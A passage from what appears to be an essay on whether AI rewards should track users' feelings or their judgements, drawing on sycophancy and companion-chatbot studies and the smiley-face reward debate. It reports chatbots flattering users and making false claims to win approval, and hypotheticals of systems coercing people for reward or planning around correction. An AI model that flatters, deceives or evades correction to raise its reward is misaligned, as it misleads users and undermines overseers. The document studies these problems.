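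The 49% figure is a difference in percentage points. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list affirmation rates of 39% for humans and 77% to 94% for the models. The models average 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. The Decoder also reads the published chart in percentage points, but Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that chatbots were "49 percent more likely" to affirm the user.

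These rates leave out most of the replies. The judge classified between 57% and 86% of each model's replies, and 68% of the human ones, as neutral or only implicitly affirming. Cheng and colleagues excluded these replies because human annotators often disagreed about which of the two categories a reply belonged in. If we count every reply, the models explicitly affirmed the user about 25% of the time and humans about 12%. The models still did so about twice as often, but the gap is 13 percentage points instead of 48.

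The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They selected posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned these comparisons in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng points out that popular online comments may not show how people respond to one another in real life, where they also flatter each other (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants. They found the same pattern using paid online workers' judgements, but leave open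 how a user's friends would compare. Meng's objection seems fair, but it doesn't affect the experiments on what flattery does to people, because those compared one kind of AI reply with another.

### Less willing to apologise

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict adapted from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right their behaviour had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

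| Effect of the flattering reply, compared with the critical one | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined conflicts. In these messages, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the flattering chatbot again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would therefore reward replies that made people less likely to apologise or admit fault.

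The critical chatbot was unusually harsh. In the live chats, its instructions were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", though in a polite tone. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Participants may therefore have marked down condemnation rather than rewarded flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) partly supports this reading. Its participants rated an objective chatbot as less respectful than an ordinary one, but their ratings of the ordinary and flattering chatbots didn't differ significantly.

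The flattered participants may also have been right about their own conflicts. The researchers asked for situations in which either side might have a reasonable case, and they never heard from the other person. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of error, because the Reddit forum had judged the writers to be at fault.

### Enjoyable or correct

Cheng and colleagues asked participants how good the replies were and how much they trusted the chatbot, but not how pleasant the replies were. Two findings favour the judgement account. First, a warm, friendly style did not significantly change how participants rated the replies' quality, although people might enjoy being told they are right in any tone. Second, similar shares of participants described the flattering chatbot (7%) and the critical one (8%) as objective or unbiased, so at least some people seem to have mistaken flattery for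 a fair assessment.

Other experiments favour the feeling account. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. People given an agreeable chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to return, while those given one that challenged them felt they had learned more. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

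In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. About 55% chose the flattering one. They were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

So people's willingness to return to a chatbot may depend mostly on how the conversation feels, while their ratings of its quality also reflect whether they believe what it told them. If this is right, a developer who combines usage figures with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is mixing measures of two different things.

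Asking separate questions about pleasantness and usefulness would help. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read conversations with a chatbot, then rate how pleasant and enjoyable it would be to talk to and, separately, how useful and worthwhile. Researchers could repeat the live-chat experiment with a neutral chatbot and ask the users themselves both sets of questions. If flattery raised pleasantness ratings but not usefulness ratings, and thumbs-ups rose with pleasantness, the feeling account would be the better explanation.

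### Liking and wanting

How much people enjoy something also doesn't always match how strongly they pursue it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls the enjoyment "liking" and the drive "wanting", and has found that they depend on partly separate systems in the brain. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as human babies do. When Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips when researchers put sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine pursued sweet food more eagerly but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

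Wanting in this sense is a pull towards something, which a person may feel even while believing it would be better to resist it. Addiction is the usual example, since people can crave a drug more as they enjoy it less.

### A month with an AI companion

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials that tested whether liking and wanting also separate when people talk to a friendly chatbot. The trials involved 3,534 people in the UK. In one, 2,028 signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks; in the other, 1,506 had a single session.

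The researchers controlled the chatbot's friendliness by adding a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activity. The five settings ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking, which meant joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. After every conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was from 0 to 100.

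| Outcome in the four-week trial | Relationship-seeking chatbots compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 points higher |
| How helpful, whole month | No significant difference (0.2 points) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
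| Emotional and social health after four weeks | No significant difference |

Habituation, the fading of a response as people get used to something, explains only part of the narrowing from 11 points to 4. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. Ratings of the colder chatbots rose by 0.19 points per session, and this increase accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing.

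A reward based on first impressions would therefore have overestimated how much people would later enjoy the friendlier chatbots. The feeling account explains this error better than the judgement account. Participants' ratings of helpfulness stayed steady all month, and they didn't need to discover a hidden fact about the chatbot to find it less engaging.

Friendlier chatbots also left people in a slightly better mood, by about 2.5 points, though this benefit shrank over the month. We don't know how long the improvement lasted after each conversation, because the researchers measured mood only immediately before and after. To compare the chatbots on the feeling target, they would need to ask people how they felt at random times of day. The health questionnaires are a partial substitute. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations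 either side, so a large average benefit or harm over the month is unlikely.

The evidence about wanting is more mixed. Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew whichever chatbot they used, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. They were also about to lose the £12 an hour the study paid, which could explain some of the sadness. Losing the pay can't easily explain why sadness grew faster with friendlier chatbots, but that difference was small and only just statistically significant.

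Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, which they describe as a sign of dependency forming. However, wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%, so we would expect 28% to show both changes if the two were unrelated. The observed share was lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together. The comparison between chatbots is more worrying, because for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the dependency pattern.

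Flattery may have contributed to these effects. In the researchers' tests, steering the model towards relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% between two settings slightly more extreme than those used in the trials. A trial that varied warmth and agreement separately could show which of the two people become attached to.

### Wanting without attraction

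Wanting without liking is a problem for simple desire theories of pleasure, which say that an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it for its own sake. Suppose a smoker, while smoking, strongly wants the feeling of the cigarette but no longer enjoys it. A simple desire theory seems to imply that the feeling is very pleasant. Berridge's rats pose the opposite problem, because they seemed to enjoy sugar without wanting it.

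Heathwood's answer, developed in later work on well-being, is to distinguish two senses of "desire". In the broad sense, people want to do whatever they are motivated to do, including going to a dull meeting out of duty. In the narrower sense, they want only what genuinely attracts them, meaning what they find appealing or are enthusiastic about. If only genuine attraction makes an experience pleasant, the smoker's craving doesn't count. The rats' lip-licking might express attraction to the taste without any drive to get more of it.

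This reply deals with the examples, but it makes the theory less distinctive. Heathwood must now explain what attraction is without saying that it is the kind of wanting that comes with enjoyment. If he says that attraction has a characteristic feel, he accepts one side of Pallies and Dietz's dilemma, and his theory becomes more like the felt-quality theories it was meant to replace.

The companion trials don't refute Heathwood's theory. Someone who is sad that her conversations are ending wants future conversations, whereas his theory concerns a person's attitude to a sensation she is having now. The trials are more of a problem for Brandt's suggestion that an experience is pleasant if it makes the person want it to continue. A participant's desire for the conversations to continue could grow each week while she found them less engaging.

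Developers who treat return visits as signs of enjoyment face the same problem. People may return to a companion app only because they feel uneasy without it. Under the feeling target, that unease counts against the app, but these developers would count each visit it causes as a success.

### Telling users the facts later

Suppose Maya leaves her brother off the guest list for a small party, and he is hurt. She asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong. It tells her she was only looking after herself, and she gives it a thumbs-up. A week later she learns that their mother had told him he was invited, and that he had already bought a train ticket.

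If Maya's thumbs-up meant that the answer was comforting, it was accurate, and learning about the ticket can't change how comforted she felt at the time. If it meant that the answer was right, she now has a reason to withdraw it. Researchers could use this difference to test the two accounts:

1. Give users either a flattering or a candid answer at random. Record whether they give it a thumbs-up, how pleasant it feels and whether they think it is right.
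2. A week later, tell a random half of each group the facts that the answer overlooked.
3. Ask everyone how they feel now, whether the answer was right and whether they would still give it a thumbs-up.

The control group, who don't learn the facts, show how much feelings and judgements change in a week anyway. Without them, researchers might mistake ordinary habituation for the effect of learning the facts.

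| What falls among people who received flattery and then learned the facts | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Judgement only | People who withdraw their thumbs-up were probably reporting a judgement, and people who keep it were probably reporting a feeling |
| Feeling only | The news hurts, but people still think the answer was reasonable. Measuring feelings for longer would count against flattery, while asking for an informed judgement would not |
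| Both | Either measure would count against flattery if the developer waited long enough. To find out what the thumbs-up meant, researchers would have to check which change better predicts who withdraws it |
| Neither | People don't believe the new facts, or don't think they matter |

Existing experiments cover parts of this test. Shoppers lowered their ratings of a chatbot when they learned that their purchases were unsuitable, but the researchers didn't ask about their mood. Cheng and colleagues waited until after the final questions to tell participants in the live chats whether their chatbot had been set up to agree or disagree with them, so we don't know whether learning this would have changed anyone's ratings.

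The closest test so far is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), in which some users saw a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic. The more explicit warnings reduced users' trust in the chatbot, their ratings of its quality and their willingness to return. But the warnings didn't reduce its influence on what users thought about their own conflicts. This isn't very surprising, because a warning label would give Maya a reason to distrust the chatbot without telling her anything about her brother. Learning about the train ticket might do more to change her mind. The experiment also shows why researchers should ask about the chatbot and the conflict separately, since a user can stop trusting the chatbot and still hold the opinion it gave her.

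The main thing a new user of a companion chatbot doesn't know is how she will feel after a month. Researchers could tell some new users, before their first conversation, that the appeal of friendly chatbots tends to fade and that a month of use brought no measurable health benefit. If these users enjoyed the conversation as much as users who weren't told this, but were less likely to recommend the chatbot, their recommendations would depend on more than enjoyment.

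## Whether a reward should track feeling or judgement

Experiments can show whether a thumbs-up reflects a feeling or a judgement, but not which of the two a developer should reward. The choice depends partly on what is worth promoting, and partly on how bad the results would be if a system were heavily optimized for an imperfect measure of either one.

### The case for feeling

One argument for the feeling target is about welfare:

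1. A reward should promote what ultimately matters for the people a system affects.
2. What ultimately matters for people is how their lives feel to them.
3. Therefore, a reward should measure how their lives feel.

One objection is that most AI systems have narrower jobs. A tax program should get the tax right whether or not anyone enjoys it. A defender can reply that correct tax returns matter because mistakes cause people worry and expense. This reply is plausible for taxes, but it assumes that only feelings ultimately matter. That view, hedonism about well-being, is the most disputed part of the argument.

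Another argument is about training:

1. Training favours anything that raises the reward, including persuading the evaluator.
2. It is easier to persuade someone that advice is good than to change what happens when she follows it.
3. What happens to her affects how she feels.
4. Therefore, a reward based on feelings leaves less room for persuasion than one based on opinions.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make a broader case for "grounded" rewards, which measure the results of a system's actions, such as a user's sleep and resting heart rate for a health assistant, or exam marks for a language tutor. Some of these signals are reports of feeling, including how tasty a cake was and how much a headache hurts. Silver and Sutton criticise "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences, because a system trained this way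 can't discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate.

Exam marks and heart rates aren't feelings, so this is an argument for waiting to see the consequences. Evaluators can also wait before they judge, and waiting improved Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant. A chatbot can also manipulate feelings, for example by cheering someone up with false good news.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that future systems may learn mainly from experience, but thinks grounded rewards would be dangerous in very capable ones. His post *Reward Function Design* describes a system that is rewarded for positive feedback and kidnaps people's families to get it. A fitness assistant rewarded for heart rate and step count might earn the most reward by forcing its user to exercise. Penalties may not prevent this, because a penalty for stealing is in practice a penalty for getting caught.

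Silver and Sutton propose a safeguard in which a learned program combines signals such as heart rate and sleep into a reward, and users' satisfaction ratings adjust the combination. If people became distressed, the reward could change before the system did much harm. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that systems acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. Byrnes answers that adjusting the combination won't help if every available combination rewards something harmful when a system pursues it far enough. A capable system might also expect the correction and plan around it.

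Developers can sometimes correct current chatbots, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o. Byrnes worries about systems that could prevent such correction. But those systems could coerce people into approving as easily as into smiling, so his criticism gives no reason for a reward to track judgement rather than feeling.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. While you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, you would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You would choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you wouldn't know they were simulated. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. The argument against hedonism is:

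1. If only feelings matter to how well your life goes, a life in the machine that feels better than your real life is better for you.
2. A life in the machine would not be better for you.
3. Therefore, feelings are not all that matters.

Bramble, who defends hedonism, lists Nozick's experience machine among three objections that many critics consider decisive. Hedonists can reply that people refuse to plug in for reasons unrelated to their own welfare, such as fear that the machine will break down or a sense of duty to their children. Nozick's description rules out some of these worries, but readers may be unable to set them aside.

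Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* offers another explanation of our reluctance to plug into the experience machine. We come to want real friends and achievements largely because pursuing them makes us happy, and we go on wanting them even when they would add nothing to our happiness. If so, we would be reluctant to plug in even if happiness were the only thing good for us. This weakens the objection to hedonism but doesn't support hedonism, because we would be just as reluctant if friendship and achievement were good in themselves.

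People may also prefer the life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. If people cared most about contact with reality, nearly all of the students should have chosen to leave, but about half chose to stay. Most chose to stay when told that their real life was in prison.

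These results suggest that attachment to a familiar life explains some refusals to plug in. But about half the students would have given up everything they knew for a real life they knew nothing about, which is surprising if only feelings matter to them. The surveys therefore weaken the evidence from Nozick's example but don't eliminate it.

We can avoid the problem of attachment by comparing two women we don't know, whose lives feel exactly the same. One woman's husband and friends love her, while the other's only pretend to. Many of us would want the first life for our own daughter, but a hedonist has to say that neither woman is better off. That position is coherent, but a developer who isn't sure of it has a reason not to maximise feeling alone, because users wouldn't notice what they had lost.

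### Smiling faces and euphoria

Nozick's experience machine raises a doubt about whether a reward should track feeling, even if a developer can measure feeling well. A long dispute between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, was mostly about measurement. Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* quotes Hibbard's 2001 proposal to build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. More intelligent machines would then receive a reward whenever people were happy.

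Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine with this reward might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) argued in *Reply to AIRisk* that this was contradictory, because a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face.

In an email, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that a machine can notice a difference without classifying things the way the developer wants. Suppose the training examples are smiling people, labelled positive, and dogs, cats and boats, labelled negative. A rule that counts smiley faces as positive fits all these labels, and so does a rule that excludes them. The machine can distinguish a smiley face from a person, but the labels don't establish whether that difference should change the classification.

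By then, Hibbard had replaced the fixed recogniser with one that would keep learning from whether people agreed with it. Yudkowsky expected this to fail in the same way, with tiny loudspeakers saying "Yes! Good job!" in place of people agreeing. Hibbard replied that humans overwhelmingly agree about what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent system would learn to classify as they do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them.

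Hibbard seems to have been right about what such systems can learn. Current language models can easily explain why a smiley face isn't a happy person. But this understanding helps only if the reward depends on it. If the reward comes from a cruder recogniser, even a system that understands the difference perfectly will score higher by making smiley faces. Similarly, the shopping chatbots learned to make false claims without becoming much worse at recognising the facts.

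Yudkowsky also raised a different kind of failure in an email that Hibbard (2003) quoted. He said that tiny mannequins would satisfy the proposed reward, but so would "euphoride", presumably a drug that makes people euphoric. *Magical Categories* adds the possibility of a machine that wires people's faces into permanent smiles.

| Outcome | Signs of happiness | Actual feeling | What has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
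| Tiny mannequins | Strong | None | The sign |
| Faces wired into a smile | Strong | Probably terrible | The sign |
| Everyone permanently drugged | Strong | Wonderful | The target, unless hedonism is true |

A perfect measure of feeling would give no reward for the mannequins or the wired faces, but a very high reward for the drugged population.

Hibbard later listed conditions for a fair test of his idea. The system should treat dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it has no reason to kill unhappy ones. It should combine people's happiness in a way that doesn't reward merely changing the population size, such as averaging, and it should give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky dismissed these conditions as irrelevant to his criticism. They don't solve the smiley-face problem, but they address a flaw in using feeling as the target. If the target simply adds up feelings,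 the death of someone with an unhappy future raises the total. Preventing this requires a moral decision that can't be derived from measurements of feeling.

### The case for judgement

The judgement target can include things that people never feel:

1. It matters whether an answer is true, whether a decision is fair and what happens to people who aren't present.
2. Evaluators can consider all of these, whereas measurements of users' feelings omit them.
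3. Therefore, a reward should follow evaluators' judgements.

An advocate of feeling can object that a reward tracking everyone's feelings would already include people outside the conversation, whom evaluators often forget. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher ratings to chatbots that took their side in a quarrel, although nobody had heard from the other person. The best reply is that developers can ask evaluators to read both sides, but can't measure the feelings of everyone a conversation affects. This only shows that judgements can take absent people into account, so developers still have to make sure that they do.

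Judgement also seems to respect people's authority over their own lives:

1. Within limits, people are entitled to decide how to live, even when another choice would feel better.
2. A system that maximised feeling would steer them away from some of these choices.
3. Therefore, a reward should follow people's considered attitudes.

Suppose Ines is caring for her dying father at home. It is exhausting, and she wants help doing it well. A chatbot trained to improve her mood might keep suggesting a nursing home. Ines may be wrong about what she can cope with, so a reward that tracks her judgement can require that she know the relevant facts before her attitude counts. This argument supports deferring only to Ines, not to a company's annotators, and only about her own life. Her father's wishes matter too.

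### Why preferences are not basic

Developers who want judgements usually collect preferences between answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor foundation because people construct them from reasons and values, such as health, beauty or humour. A developer who doesn't know those reasons can't easily predict what the person would want in a new situation.

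Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people evaluate options by several standards, weigh the standards against one another where they can, and then decide. Sometimes they can't weigh them. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom may be unable to rank the two, yet not consider them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country would make her prefer it, and it may not. A single score can't represent this, because two numbers are always either equal or ranked.

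This objection is stronger against rewarding raw preferences than against rewarding considered judgements. Annotators already tend to judge answers against standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness instead of reporting what they personally want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score may be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. For general-purpose assistants, they propose using standards of good assistance that everyone with a stake in the system has agreed on. The reward would still track judgement, but evaluators would judge what a good assistant would do instead of which answer they prefer. The difficulty is getting people to agree on the standards.

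### Attitudes adapted to bad circumstances

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum point out that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Suppose Rosa has been a live-in carer for twenty years and has rarely had a free evening. Her agency's scheduling app books her every night, and she says this suits her. Telling her about employment law or other carers' hours might not change her mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that preferences that adapt to oppressive conditions aren't necessarily better or worse informed than the ones they replaced, so asking for informed preferences doesn't solve the problem.

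Measuring feelings helps if Rosa is exhausted every night despite approving of her schedule. But feelings can adapt too. If she has become content with very little, a reward that tracks feeling will also score her schedule highly.

The agency could give her a month of free evenings and then ask her again. This resembles Mill's requirement that judges have experienced both options. If she still preferred working every night, her approval would be better evidence that the schedule was good for her. But someone would have to decide which alternatives to offer and how long she needed to get used to them.

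### Butlin's test

Butlin's test for a target is whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. Applying the test requires some view of what makes a life good, and philosophers disagree about that, so Butlin suggests checking the target against a list of commonly proposed goods. Butlin also advises caution about any target that would give a high score to a life of simulated experience or direct brain stimulation.

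| Goods on the list | High score on the feeling target | High score on the judgement target, with the person as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and happiness | Guaranteed | Likely, though she might approve of a life she doesn't enjoy |
| Friendship and virtue | Convincing imitations would do | Likely, if she has to know whether her friends are real |
| Knowledge and achievement | Only as far as they affect feelings | Likely, unless she has learned not to expect them |

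If friendship and knowledge are good in themselves, a reward that tracks feeling fails the test. A hedonist would deny that they are, so the test can't refute hedonism. But it does show how much people could lose if a developer relied on hedonism and it turned out to be false.

The failure is less serious in ordinary life. Butlin mainly discusses the human reward function, our innate tendency to treat things such as food and company as valuable when we learn. Psychologists think people are also naturally motivated to learn and explore, so a life rich in this kind of reward would probably include knowledge and skill. A reward that tracks feeling would probably also favour friends and absorbing activities, because most people need them to feel good for long. This protection weakens as systems become better at producing pleasure directly, and disappears in the experience machine.

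A reward that tracks judgement does better than one that tracks feeling, but only when the person living the life makes the judgement and her attitudes haven't adapted to deprivation. A panel of doctors could approve every medical answer Rosa received while her life went badly. That wouldn't be a fault in a medical chatbot, whose job is narrower than making her life good. But passing Butlin's test therefore depends on whom the developer asks and what the questions are about.

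### Combining the two

The obvious compromise is a weighted sum:

score = w × feeling + (1 − w) × judgement

A reward of w × feeling + (1 − w) × judgement keeps a system from ignoring either target, but someone has to choose w. Suppose Edwin's feelings total +5 if a chatbot falsely tells him his school is open and −5 if it tells him the truth, while evaluators rate the lie −10 and the truth +10. The lie scores higher than the truth if w is more than two thirds. If the evaluators' scale runs only from −5 to +5, the lie scores higher if w is more than one half. A weight of 0.6 would therefore reward honesty on the first scale and lying on the second, so a figure such as Meta's weight of 0.3 on hearts means little unless we know the scales. We can't use hybrid theories of pleasure to set w, because they explain what makes an experience pleasant rather than how much pleasure is worth.

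If a reward adds a score for pleasure to a score for accuracy, enough pleasure can make up for any falsehood. A developer could prevent this by setting a minimum standard of accuracy and choosing the most pleasant answer that meets it. Someone then has to set the minimum and decide whether an answer that just misses it is worse than a much less pleasant one that just passes.

Alternatively, evaluators could receive information about people's feelings and decide how much it should count. They could ignore Edwin's happiness about the school but give great weight to a patient's pain. This avoids giving feeling a fixed weight relative to everything else. However, the developer has to choose the evaluators and decide what they see. If they see only a summary of a patient's worst and final moments, they might overlook how long the pain lasted. A system could also still influence them by producing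 misleading signs of happiness.

In Silver and Sutton's proposal, users' satisfaction adjusts how the reward combines other signals. But "satisfaction" is ambiguous. If it means a considered verdict, the reward ultimately depends on users' judgement, and if it means being pleased, it depends on their feelings.

A developer could also count approval only when it depends on the outcome. Suppose a travel assistant recommends a train. The developer tells some evaluators that the train arrived on time and others that it was cancelled, then asks whether the recommendation was good. Approval would be weak evidence of a good outcome if 90% approved in the first case and 85% in the second, and much stronger evidence if the figures were 80% and 20%.

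This condition would discount Edwin's thumbs-up, which he would give whether or not the school was open. It would also discount approval from someone like Rosa if she had learned to approve of whatever happened. But it could penalise good advice that turned out badly by chance. The assistant may have had no way of knowing about the cancellation, and sensible evaluators might still approve of its recommendation. Averaging results over many journeys would reduce the effect of luck on the reward, but this wouldn't help with rare decisions such as whether to have an operation.

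The developer also has to define a good outcome. For a train journey, arriving on time may be enough. But if a chatbot tells a writer that her novel isn't ready to publish, she may be miserable for a month but write a better book a year later. Whether that outcome was good depends on how much her misery counts against the better book, and on whether she or someone else should decide.
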